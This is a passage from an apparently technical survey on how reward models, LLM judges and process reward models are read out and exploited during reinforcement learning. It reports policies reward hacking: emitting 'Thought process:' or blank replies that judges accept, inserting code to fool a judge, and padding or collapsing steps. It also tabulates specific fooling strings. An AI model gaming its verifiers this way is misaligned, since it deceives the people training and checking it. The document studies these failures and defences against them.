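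Wang and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of causal attention and rotary encoding. In a test with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, they blocked attention between documents but kept the rotary encoding. The changes in accuracy suggested that causal attention generally favours distant content, while rotary encoding favours nearby content. For a judge that gives its verdict at the end, the first response is the more distant one.

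Applying the same blocking to pairwise judging gives mixed support for the account. With Llama 3 8B, the preference for the first response reversed, as the account predicts. Accuracy fell to 43.7% when the correct response came first and was 66.7% when it came second. With Qwen1.5 7B, however, the preference for the first response grew, so rotary encoding evidently doesn't favour nearby text in every model. Accuracy was 60.7% with the correct response first and 44.1% with it second, compared with 62.1% and 54.3% in normal use.

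An ordinary scalar-head model scores each response separately, so response order can't bias it as it can the joint scorer in *You Only Judge Once*. Letting the joint scorer's responses attend to one another, as Wang and colleagues do, would allow the first response's score to reflect the later ones, but nobody appears to have tried this with that scorer.

There also seems to be no published experiment that varies only the positional encoding of a reward model. The role of rotary encoding in reward models' position bias and in their errors on long inputs is therefore inferred from work on language models and generative judges. A base model learns to use its encoding during pretraining, so a fair test would require pretraining it twice, which would take a lot of compute. *Shifting Mechanisms* compares language models with different encodings, so a first step that takes less compute might be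 to train reward models from a matched set of such models, using the same preference pairs.

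## Generative verifiers and the token that carries the verdict

A generative verifier has no scalar head, so the reward has to come from its text output. The readout then includes the prompt template, the token or string that gives the verdict, and the program that turns the verdict into a number.

### From a verdict to a number

In the simplest version, the verifier receives a template with the question, the response and often a reference answer, ending in a request for "Yes" or "No". Each token's logit comes from the hidden state at the end of the template, $h$, and the token's row of the unembedding matrix. Ignoring all other tokens, the probability of "Yes" is

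$$P(\text{Yes}) = \sigma\big((w_{\text{Yes}} - w_{\text{No}})\cdot h\big)$$

where $w_{\text{Yes}}$ and $w_{\text{No}}$ are the two rows. This is a linear head on one hidden state, followed by a sigmoid. The main differences from a scalar head are that $h$ comes after the whole template, so it can depend on the reference answer, and that the reward can't exceed 1.

A program can use the probability of "Yes" as the reward, or it can give 1 if "Yes" is more probable than "No" and 0 otherwise. Under the 1-or-0 rule, a change of wording that moves the probability from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the reward as much as one that moves it from 0.01 to 0.99. Using the probability directly avoids parsing text, but the probability assigned to other tokens can still distort the reward. If "Yes" has probability 0.2 and "No" has 0.1, the reward is 0.2, or 0.67 if the two probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

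Other verifiers write out their reasoning first, and a program then searches the text for a verdict. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) describes this step for seven verifiers. Most put a 1 or 0 in a box, while one writes "Final Decision: Yes" or "No". If the text contains several verdicts, the program uses the last one. If it finds none, perhaps because the verifier ran out of tokens, it gives no reward. The verdict token still comes from a single hidden state, but that state depends on the verifier's own reasoning as well as the response.

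Treating a missing verdict as a rejection is the safe choice during training, but it can make a verifier look more robust than it is. One of the seven, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, wrote its verdicts between answer tags, although its prompt asked for a box. A program that looked only for boxes would have rejected every response, and the verifier would have seemed impossible to fool. Treating a missing verdict as an acceptance would be much worse, because a policy could earn reward by writing anything that kept the verifier from finishing.

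A policy can also confuse a judge that has no such parsing rule. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports reinforcement learning experiments in which an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its answers to search tasks. The code led the judge to accept wrong answers. Adding a separate check on the style of the answer stopped the exploit.

A verifier can also read two responses and name the better one. The reward is then 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, or the probability of the winning letter. The reward depends on the opposing response, and often on which response comes first, as with the pairwise judges in the previous section. If a program scores an unreadable verdict as a tie worth 0.5, a policy that wins 30% of its comparisons would gain by making every verdict unreadable. Scoring unreadable verdicts as losses removes this incentive, but it also penalizes good responses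 when the verifier makes a formatting mistake.

### Accepting an empty answer

Generative verifiers are common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where each question comes with a reference answer. Hand-written rules can also check answers against the reference, but they miss many equivalent answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three sets of rules on answers from a strong reasoning model. Nearly everything the rules accepted was correct, but one set rejected 22% of correct answers on the hardest maths dataset, and the three rejected 42% to 65% on general science. A typical error was rejecting 45° when the reference was $\pi/4$.

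A language model can recognise that 45° equals $\pi/4$. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models used as judges also reject responses that contain no answer. It used ten such responses: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in four languages. Each was paired with about 18,000 questions from five test sets. GSM8K, MATH and AIME contain maths problems, while Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning are broader. General-purpose judges had to answer YES or NO with no explanation, and specialised verifiers used their own templates.

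Every acceptance in this test is a false positive. The table shows the average false positive rate across all responses and test sets, and the highest rate for any single response on any test set, both in per cent.

| Verifier | Average | Highest | Response with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | Blank space, AIME |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9 | 92.0 | Blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | "Thought process:", GSM8K |
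| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | "Let's solve this problem…", GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3 | 54.1 | "Thought process:", Multi-subject |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 | Blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 | "Thought process:", AIME |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | "Let's solve this problem…", GSM8K |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1 | 11.5 | Blank space, NaturalReasoning |
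| Master-RM 32B | 0.8 | 5.4 | "Respuesta", NaturalReasoning |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.1 | 2.9 | Colon, NaturalReasoning |

A verifier with a low average can still have one reliable weakness. General-Verifier has a lower average than GPT-4o, but it accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of AIME problems and a full stop on none of them.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the response. The results of removing the question from the prompt support this explanation. Qwen2.5 72B's average false positive rate fell from 87.6% to 0% on GSM8K and from 54.0% to 0% on AIME, though only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning. GPT-4o and o1 also fit the explanation, since both were fooled far more often on GSM8K's grade-school problems than on AIME's harder ones. Llama 3 70B doesn't fit, because its rate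 was higher on AIME (89.1%) than on GSM8K (83.4%), although it presumably solves few AIME problems. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate was also higher on AIME (28.2%) than on GSM8K (4.7%).

Newer judges vary just as widely. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen models from 2026 with 14 worthless responses on 471 maths problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone opening brace on 84.7% of them but "Thought process:" on only 3.2%. The prompt didn't include the question, so leaving the question out isn't a reliable fix. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5%, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other 12 responses. That is a large improvement, but these strings were already public, and a policy can try others.

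### When a policy trains against a judge

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when a training run failed. They were training Qwen2.5 7B with Qwen2.5 72B as the judge, and the 7B model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, the trained policy answered "Thought Process:" 94.3% of the time, and most of its other responses were similar openings. The judge rated about 90% of these responses correct.

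The run's KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.01. If the starting policy wrote "Thought Process:" as a complete response once in ten billion tries, writing it every time would incur a penalty of $0.01 \times \ln 10^{10}$, or about 0.23, for an average reward of about 0.9. The run also rescaled its rewards, so the actual balance differed. Capping the reward at 1 doesn't help either, because a falsely accepted response gets the same reward as a correct one.

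Verifier errors do much less damage when a policy can't learn to cause them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of imperfect verifiers. In one experiment it cites, researchers reversed the rewards on a random 40% of questions, and a Qwen2.5 7B policy still reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. In another, by Egashira and colleagues, "python" triggered false acceptances from the checker, and the policy's accuracy was 0.6% instead of 85.6%. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because it offered too little advantage over an honest attempt.

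### Whether written reasoning helps

Reasoning could help a judge notice that a response contains no answer. Zhao and colleagues had four judges write out their reasoning five times and took the majority verdict. The table compares the resulting false positive rates (%) with those for an immediate verdict.

| Judge | All five sets: immediate | All five sets: reasoning and vote | GSM8K: immediate | GSM8K: reasoning and vote |
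|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6 | 40.4 | 12.8 | 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8 | 50.9 | 87.6 | 95.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9 | 41.5 | 79.1 | 77.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 69.4 | 83.4 | 96.7 |

Three of the four judges did better overall, but three did worse on GSM8K, and Qwen2.5 7B went from fairly robust to accepting almost anything. Voting may account for some of this. If five verdicts are independent and each has a 60% chance of accepting a bad response, the majority accepts it 68% of the time, compared with 32% if each has a 40% chance. Voting therefore makes a judge's usual verdict more likely, whether or not that verdict is right. Testing a single reasoned verdict would separate the effect of reasoning from that of voting.

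A training experiment shows one way reasoning can cause the error. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained a small Qwen2.5 policy on MATH problems, using rewards from General-Verifier, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. All five runs collapsed, and in each the verifier falsely accepted about half of the 8,000 responses. Many responses broke off early or contained no answer, and the verifier supplied the missing answer in its reasoning and then approved it.

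Suppose the question is $12 \times 15$, the reference is 180, and the response ends after "First, we multiply". If the verifier writes "this gives 180, which matches the reference", it has supplied the correct answer itself, and "Yes" becomes the natural continuation of that text. General-Verifier's template may encourage this. The version that Zhao and colleagues used starts with instructions to reason step by step and box the final answer, which suit a model solving the problem, and only later includes an instruction not to solve it.

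With Qwen3-30B as a judge that gave its verdict in the first token, five of ten runs collapsed, and most of the responses it wrongly accepted were empty. The comparison shows that written reasoning alone doesn't prevent collapse, but not that reasoning makes collapse more likely, because the two verifiers also differ in size and training. A 7-billion-parameter policy that Li and colleagues trained against Qwen3-30B solved more problems and exploited the judge less, but each of the three runs still produced between 96 and 191 false acceptances.

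General-Verifier can be useful in other conditions. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with both rules and General-Verifier, and it averaged 60.6% on maths benchmarks, compared with 58.7% with rules alone. The verifier checked only answers that the rules had rejected, and responses could run to 8,192 tokens, so fewer would have been cut off before reaching an answer.

Outside maths, reasoning judges may make reward hacking harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 study, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, in which policies exploited non-reasoning judges at every size tested. Policies trained against reasoning judges wrote text that also fooled the separate judge used to evaluate them, which let them score well with that judge and win 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark.

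### Adding more judges

A panel of different judges should be harder to fool than one judge voting five times, but only if the judges make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report a finding by Kohli (2026) that nine leading judges were worth about two independent votes. If every pair of judges had the same correlation $\rho$ between their errors, $n$ votes would be worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

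independent ones. Nine votes worth two would then imply a correlation of about 0.44. In the same study, better ways of combining the verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

These figures describe errors on ordinary examples, but a policy needs only one string that fools enough of the panel. Judges can differ widely in which strings they accept. On MATH, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as correct on 57.7% of problems, GPT-4o on 29.0% and o1 on 8.5%. If a response had to pass all three, a blank space would succeed at most 8.5% of the time. The panel would also reject more correct answers, since any one judge could veto them. Gupta and Joshi found no study that tested such combinations in reinforcement learning.

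### Which exploit a policy finds first

A judge may accept a string every time, but reinforcement learning can't reward the string until the policy produces it. Lyu and colleagues therefore combine the two rates in a quantity they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot p \cdot \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of responses in each training step, $p$ is how often the starting policy produces the string, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the string. Exposure is therefore the expected number of times per step that the judge rewards the string at the start of training.

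In one run with 256 responses per step, 2.13% of the policy's responses claimed that an advanced analysis had confirmed the answer, and the judge accepted this claim on 61% of problems. Multiplying these three numbers gives an exposure of 3.3. Only 0.59% of responses claimed that unnamed theorems proved the answer. The judge accepted that claim on 90% of problems, for an exposure of 1.4. The policy exploited the first claim, even though the judge accepted the second on more problems.

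The experiments used Qwen2.5 1.5B as the policy, seven verifiers and 14 kinds of worthless response. The policy almost never wrote such responses on its own (19 times in 174,760 samples), so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on its own correct answers mixed with these responses, then trained it with GRPO for 300 steps. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first kind of response exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It also had the highest false positive rate in six of those runs, but was the kind the policy produced most often in only two.

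The strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in these runs, far more than one would expect by accident. But Lyu and colleagues also did six further runs where only two strings appeared, in 3% to 3.8% of the data. Before training, they recorded the predicted string and a range of steps for its takeoff, and both predictions were right every time. When they blocked one string by rule, exposure correctly predicted the next exploit in three of four runs.

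This is good evidence about which known exploit will dominate once a policy already produces several, but much weaker evidence about whether a policy will discover one. None of the three control runs without added strings led to exploitation, but 300 steps with a small policy may be too few to find rare exploits.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. GRPO divides each response's lead over its group's average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight where a share $q$ of responses earns a reward of 1, each of those responses gets an advantage of

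$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If one response in eight earns the reward, its advantage is 2.47. If six do, each has an advantage of only 0.54. On a hard problem, a wrongly accepted response may be the only one rewarded, so training reinforces it strongly. On an easy problem, several correct answers are rewarded too, so training reinforces the wrong one less.

In six of the 46 runs, a second string later replaced the first exploit, and the judge accepted it more often. Once a string that works 61% of the time appears in nearly every response in a group, the average reward is about 0.61, so repeating that string no longer earns an advantage on average. A string that works 90% of the time does, provided the policy still produces it occasionally.

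### What the judge gets to read

The program that selects the judge's input can also make exploits possible. Lyu and colleagues send the judge only the contents of the last non-empty box in the response, or the last 1,000 characters if there is no box.

If a policy boxes its answer, the judge sees only that answer, so poor reasoning before it isn't penalized. Without a box, the policy can put up to 1,000 characters of any text into the judge's prompt, including claims that the answer is correct. The strings in the study contained no box, so they reached the judge unchanged. Rejecting every response without a box would have blocked them in that form, but it would also have rejected correct unboxed answers, and a policy might learn to put the same strings inside a box.

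The study wouldn't have counted that last exploit, because its detectors treat any response with a non-empty box as a genuine attempt. To check that the setup could detect exploitation, Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted every answer without a box. The policy began to exploit it at step 150, after about 300 rewards for such answers.

Like cutting a long input from the left, the 1,000-character limit also hides the start of a long response that has no box.

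### Verifiers that give only a verdict

Huang and colleagues compared what they call generative verifiers, which write out their reasoning, with what they call a discriminative verifier, xVerify, which outputs only "Correct" or "Incorrect". They tested 13 kinds of worthless response on 471 maths problems, including empty symbols, gibberish and unsupported claims that the answer was right. The table shows each verifier's highest false positive rate among the six kinds of response they report in their main results.

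| Verifier | Output | Highest rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Reasoning, then verdict | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Reasoning, then verdict | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | Reasoning, then verdict | 37.8 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier 1.5B | Reasoning, then verdict | 35.0 |
| General-Verifier 1.5B | Reasoning, then verdict | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reasoning, then verdict | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Reasoning, then verdict | 1.3 |
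| xVerify 3B | Verdict only | 1.1 |
| xVerify 0.5B | Verdict only | 0.4 |

The difference persisted in training. With R1-Distill-Verifier, the reward began to rise without a matching improvement after about 450 steps, as the policy learned to write a single brace or long gibberish. With xVerify 3B, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. In six runs by Lyu and colleagues, policies never exploited xVerify 0.5B, even though they had learned to write the worthless strings beforehand.

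Huang and colleagues give two explanations. Reasoning gives a bad response more text to influence before the verdict, and training on a binary decision teaches a verifier to ignore irrelevant features. Both are plausible, but the comparison can't establish either, because xVerify also differs in training data and prompt. The comparison also doesn't test a scalar head, because xVerify is a language model that gives its verdict as text, which makes it a generative verifier without the reasoning by the definition used here.

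Skipping the reasoning isn't enough to make a judge reject worthless responses. The general-purpose judges in Zhao and colleagues' main test also gave immediate verdicts, and Qwen2.5 72B accepted 66.8% of them. The same model did about as well as xVerify 3B in the table above, where it wrote out its reasoning, but the two studies used different strings, problems and prompts. Huang and colleagues left the question out of the prompt for judges without special training, and doing so greatly reduced Qwen2.5 72B's errors in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

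The 0.5-billion-parameter version of xVerify did best of all, so size doesn't explain xVerify's robustness. A small verifier can look robust simply by rejecting too much, as Qwen2.5 0.5B seems to. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it had the lowest false positive rate of its family but agreed with human judgments little more than chance would produce. xVerify 0.5B doesn't have this problem, since it was 98.5% accurate on an even mix of right and wrong answers from Lyu and colleagues' policy. It does miss some unusual correct answers. Of the correct responses that the rules had failed to match, it recognised 62%, xVerify 3B recognised 78%, and General-Verifier recognised 86%.

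A reward model with a scalar head can make the same trade. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its verdicts depend on a score threshold, and lowering that threshold would reject fewer correct responses but accept more wrong ones. A generative verifier in another study they cite accepted 33.6% of wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The difference in acceptance rates between correct and wrong responses is 58.8 points for AceMath and 50.2 for the generative verifier. If errors were random, this difference would determine the strength of the learning signal, so the two models would provide signals of fairly similar strength.

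But the tests used different data, and AceMath's wrong responses were artificially corrupted solutions. A reward model can have a low false positive rate on such responses and still give high scores to bad text that a policy might find. The scalar-head models that ranked gibberish above GPT-5's answers are an example.

### Changing the training data

Retraining a verifier while keeping its form of verdict separates the effect of the training data from that of the readout more cleanly, and Zhao and colleagues' table includes such a comparison. Qwen2.5 7B had an average false positive rate of 12.6%. Fine-tuning it on 160,000 labelled responses produced Multi-sub RM, which had a rate of 1.1%. For Master-RM 7B, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences from solutions, all labelled as wrong, to the training data, and the rate fell to 0.1%.

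All three models give an immediate YES or NO, so the readout can't explain the improvement. The fine-tuned models used a different template from the base model, which may account for part of the first drop. Multi-sub RM and Master-RM share a template, so the second drop must come from the added examples or from random variation in training. Master-RM was about as accurate as Multi-sub RM on ordinary responses (94.5% versus 95.0% on one benchmark, and 84.4% versus 82.5% on a harder one). However, Zhao and colleagues didn't train a policy against Master-RM.

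Fine-tuning doesn't always improve robustness. Huang and colleagues made R1-Distill-Verifier by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 20,000 examples of correct judgments. Lyu and colleagues found that this raised its accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%, but it also accepted a lone opening brace more often, 63% of the time instead of 13%. The fine-tuned verifier's prompt included the question while the original's didn't, so the training may not explain the whole increase.

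Li and colleagues did test retraining under optimisation. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on a mixture of correct answers, ordinary wrong answers and responses that fool judges, then repeated the ten MATH runs. None collapsed, whereas five had before, and average false acceptances per run fell from 655 to 42. The retrained judge still output its verdict as a single token, so better training data can prevent this kind of collapse without changing the readout.

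## Process reward models and the rule that combines step scores

A process reward model (PRM) can reward bad responses even if each of its step scores is reasonable, because the policy controls how many steps it writes. A score of 0.95 for the line "Let's check this" may be correct, but if the rule that combines step scores rewards extra lines, adding such lines still raises the reward. This differs from a judge accepting an empty answer, which is an error in the judgment itself.

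### Where a step ends and what its score estimates

Many systems end a step at each double line break, as Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) do in *Stop Summation*. Others teach the policy to put each step between tags, as Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) do in *ScalePRM*. Either way, the policy writes the boundaries, so it can split one step into several or merge several into one.

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) insert a special marker token at the end of each step and read the step's score there. A small two-layer network maps the marker's hidden state to two logits, "correct" and "incorrect", and a softmax turns them into a probability. Training covers the score at every marker, whereas an ordinary reward model's mid-response outputs are untrained.

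PRMs also differ in whether they estimate the chance that the solution will reach the right answer or whether each step is correct. Suppose a policy solves 5% of problems of some kind, and it starts a response with "Let's define the variables." A PRM that estimates correctness should score this step near 1, because it contains no error, while one that estimates success should score it near 0.05, because the step hardly changes the policy's chance of solving the problem.

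### Five rules and what they pay for

Call the step scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$. The common rules are

$$R_{\text{last}} = r_n,\quad R_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t} r_t,\quad R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} r_t,\quad R_{\text{min}} = \min_t r_t,\quad R_{\text{prod}} = \prod_{t} r_t$$

The last score suits a PRM that estimates eventual success, because the final estimate accounts for the whole solution. The product suits a PRM that estimates step correctness, because if $r_t$ is the probability that step $t$ is correct given that all earlier steps were, the product is the probability that the solution contains no error. Summing success estimates makes less sense, since each one predicts the same final outcome and the sum counts that outcome once per step.

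Suppose a PRM scores the three steps of a solution 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. The policy could add three trivial steps that score 0.95 each, or merge the original three into one step that scores 0.6.

| Rule | Original | Three trivial steps added | Merged into one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Sum | 2.00 | 4.85 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
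| Product | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.60 |

Padding a solution with extra steps raises its combined score under the last-score, sum and mean rules. Merging a mistaken step with others raises it under the minimum and product rules, but only if the PRM overlooks mistakes more easily in a longer step. An accurate PRM would give the merged step a low score because it still contains the mistake.

The minimum and product favour short solutions even without such an oversight. If a PRM has an independent 10% chance of wrongly giving each good step a low score, a one-step solution has no wrongly low scores 90% of the time, and a ten-step solution only 35% of the time. With the product, a solution with twenty steps scored at 0.98 each gets 0.67, while one with five such steps gets 0.90.

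When a response has only one step, all five rules return the same number, so none of them can correct for a PRM that gives a useless opening line a high score.

The rule for combining step scores may hardly matter when nothing has been optimised against the PRM. Gadetsky and colleagues chose among eight ordinary responses from each of four policies, using either the last step's score or the product of all the step scores, and average accuracy differed by at most one point between the two rules.

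### Training on the sum and on the minimum

Reinforcement learning credits each step with its return, which is based on the rewards from that step onward. The standard return sums these rewards, usually discounting later ones. Cheng and colleagues point out that people who use PRMs to select responses often take the minimum step score instead, and argue that training should maximise the minimum too.

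Their method follows from that objective. Let $w$ be the step with the lowest score. That score alone determines the value of the response. The steps before $w$ led up to it, so they share the blame, while the steps after it had no effect on the minimum. The return is therefore

$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_w & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

To get this return from ordinary reinforcement learning code, they transform the scores first:

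$$r_t^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_t/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_t$$

The weights sum to one and are largest for the lowest scores. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to step $w$, and the undiscounted sum of the transformed scores approaches $G_t$. For the scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the transformed scores sum to 0.20 at $T = 0.1$ and 0.55 at $T = 1$.

A nine-step response from training shows how summation differs from the min-form method. Three steps plan the solution and six carry it out. Four of the six solving steps are wrong, and the PRM gives those four negative scores. Under summation, the planning steps have returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and the solving steps have returns between −0.17 and −1.24, so training would make planning more likely and solving less likely. With the min-form method at $T = 1$, all nine returns are negative, and the first wrong step has the most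 negative one (−0.32).

The training runs, however, used $T = 0.1$. At that value, the same formula would give each of the first five steps about −0.66, so the planning would be penalized as much as the first mistake. That still removes the incentive to plan without ever solving the problem.

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K, a dataset with human labels for each reasoning step, and used it to train Qwen2.5 policies on about 8,000 maths problems. When they summed the step rewards, training collapsed at step 25, even when an automatic check of the final answer provided extra reward on a tenth of the problems. Average accuracy fell from 39.5% before training to around 30% by step 80. With the min-form method, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. Both methods used the same PRM, so the difference in credit assignment probably caused the collapse.

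The min-form method also made the PRM roughly as useful as an answer check. With Qwen2.5-Math 7B, the policy averaged 49.3% over five benchmarks using the PRM alone, 48.3% using answer checks alone, and 53.3% using the PRM plus checks on a tenth of the problems. The apparent benefit of combining them comes almost entirely from AMC23, which has only 40 questions. On the other four benchmarks, all three policies averaged between 45% and 46%. These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which overstates the performance of any method that collapses later.

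The improvement may not come from the minimum itself. At $T = 1$, the transformed total is closer to a mean than to a minimum, yet a Qwen2.5 7B policy improved from 38.6% to 42.8%. It reached the same 42.8% at $T = 0.01$, where the total is almost exactly the minimum, and 45.6% at $T = 0.1$. The main benefit may be that the return no longer grows with the number of steps. A plain mean would also achieve this, but Cheng and colleagues didn't train a policy on one.

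### Planning, giant steps and empty replies

Cheng and colleagues saw policies exploit the PRM in three ways, but attribute only one, planning without solving, to summation. The nine-step example predicts this behavior. One such response divided a trigonometry problem into seven steps with headings and described what to do in each, but never calculated anything.

They trace another failure, in which the policy wrote its whole response as one very long step, to the baseline, a typical reward that training subtracts so that only better-than-usual responses gain probability. In one version, they subtracted the average step reward of the other responses at every step. Suppose this average is 0.1 and two responses each have a transformed total of 0.6. A one-step response then gets $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$, while a ten-step response gets $0.6 - 1.0 = -0.4$. The policy learned to stop writing the double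 line breaks that separate steps. A baseline computed over tokens and scaled by the maximum response length avoided this in their runs.

In the remaining failure, the model replied only with a phrase such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing. This happened at about step 270 even with the min-form method, and eventually in every experiment that used only PRM rewards. Neither summation nor the baseline explains it. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to causal attention, because the PRM scores the line without information that nothing follows, and they call the problem inevitable with current PRMs.

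What the PRM estimates seems at least as important. An empty reply contains no mistakes, so a PRM trained only to detect mistakes is unlikely to give it a low score, even if it could detect that the reply had ended.

Answer checks, the suggested remedy, can also fail. In one run that combined these checks with doubled PRM rewards, long, repetitive responses began to pass the check at step 361, and training collapsed within five updates. The PRM didn't penalise the repetition, which its training data didn't cover.

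### The same readout with different labels

Gadetsky and colleagues compared two PRMs that help separate these explanations. Both started from Qwen2.5 14B and used the same readout and solutions from PRM800K. The supervised PRM learned from human labels, while the unsupervised one learned from the base model's own probabilities for "+" and "−" after each step, computed over several solutions at once. Both then supplied rewards to Cheng and colleagues' published min-form system, with three policies and three seeds each.

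Every policy trained on the supervised PRM's scores ended up writing empty or very short replies, which that PRM scored at about 0.65. Qwen2.5-Math 7B was doing this in fewer than 50 iterations. With the unsupervised PRM, both Qwen2.5-Math policies completed 532 iterations without signs of reward hacking. The smaller one averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% for training on answer checks. Both PRMs use causal attention, so it doesn't make empty replies inevitable.

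The general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B policy exploited the unsupervised PRM in a different way. After about 100 iterations, it wrote one correct opening step and stopped. For example, when asked for the sum of the values of $n$ for which $|2n-7| = 3$, it wrote out only the two cases, and the PRM scored this response 0.99.

The two PRMs differed in training method as well as labels, so Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third, using the supervised method with labels from the unsupervised PRM. With this PRM, Qwen2.5 7B no longer gave empty replies and instead put its entire solution into one long step. This is good evidence that the labels, more than the readout or the training method, determined whether the policy learned to give empty replies.

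A complete solution in one step is much less harmful than an opening line, because the solution can be correct. But it defeats the purpose of a PRM, which then gives one score to the whole response.

Both kinds of one-step response appeared in the system whose baseline was meant to prevent them, so the faulty baseline can't be the only cause. The minimum rule may also contribute, because each extra step adds another chance of a low score. Training on the same PRM with the mean or last score instead of the minimum would test this.

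Mixing in answer checks on 10% of the problems didn't reliably help either. In one run with the smallest policy and the supervised PRM, hacking began earlier with the checks than without them.

### Two PRMs read by two rules

*Reward Under Attack* tests PRMs using different rules for combining step scores. It uses the last step's score for two Skywork models, which estimate eventual success, and the lowest step score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained to locate the first wrong step.

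Changes of style hardly affected either 7-billion-parameter model. Rephrasing the steps, lengthening or shortening them, and reordering text within them changed the average reward by at most 0.04. The table shows the average change in reward when the logic no longer held.

| Change | Qwen, minimum | Skywork, last |
|---|---|---|
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
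| Question swapped for an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The averages don't support the claim in the paper's text that Skywork reliably penalises the mismatch in swapped questions while Qwen largely misses it. They do show that Qwen reacts much more strongly than Skywork to a false assumption, and the rule for combining step scores could explain part of that gap. A low score at one step always lowers the minimum, but the last step's score can still be high. Applying both rules to both models' step scores would settle whether the rule contributes, without any new training.

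*Reward Under Attack* then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2024. With the smaller Skywork model as the reward, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4% (about one problem in 30). With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The abstract reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. A policy this small can solve almost no AIME problems, so the runs show that the reward can rise without any progress, but not whether these PRMs would help on easier problems.

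With Skywork as the reward model, the policy learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning. To measure how much of the gain in reward came from style, the study rephrased the trained policy's responses to AIME 2025 problems. The average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after it and 0.472 after rephrasing, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain. The paper attributes the rest to content. If so, most of the remaining gain did not come from correct content, given the policy's accuracy during training.

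For Qwen, the policy wrote one sentence promising to solve the problem step by step, and it scored 1.0. Taking the minimum can't explain this, since all the rules give the same score to a one-step response. The two models' training targets explain it better. The sentence contains no mistake, so a score for correctness should be high, but a score for the chance of success should be low because this policy almost never solves an AIME problem.

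The paper nevertheless credits the minimum rule with protecting Qwen in another test, a search for added tokens that raise the reward of flawed solutions. The smaller Skywork model's reward rose from 0.24 to 0.95, while Qwen's fell from 0.66 to 0.44. The paper's explanation is that raising one step's score lowers others.

The 7-billion-parameter Skywork model casts doubt on this. It uses the last step's score, yet its reward rose only from 0.29 to 0.35, so model size could explain much of the resistance. The Qwen model also has a different training target, and its test changed a different part of the input. A search for high rewards that ends below its starting point has failed, so its result is little evidence of how high the reward can go. The policy later got 1.0 from the same model under the same rule.

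### The same PRM read by two rules

In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) kept the PRM fixed and changed only the rule that combines step scores. They started from correct solutions and searched for edits that made the final answer wrong but raised the reward from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

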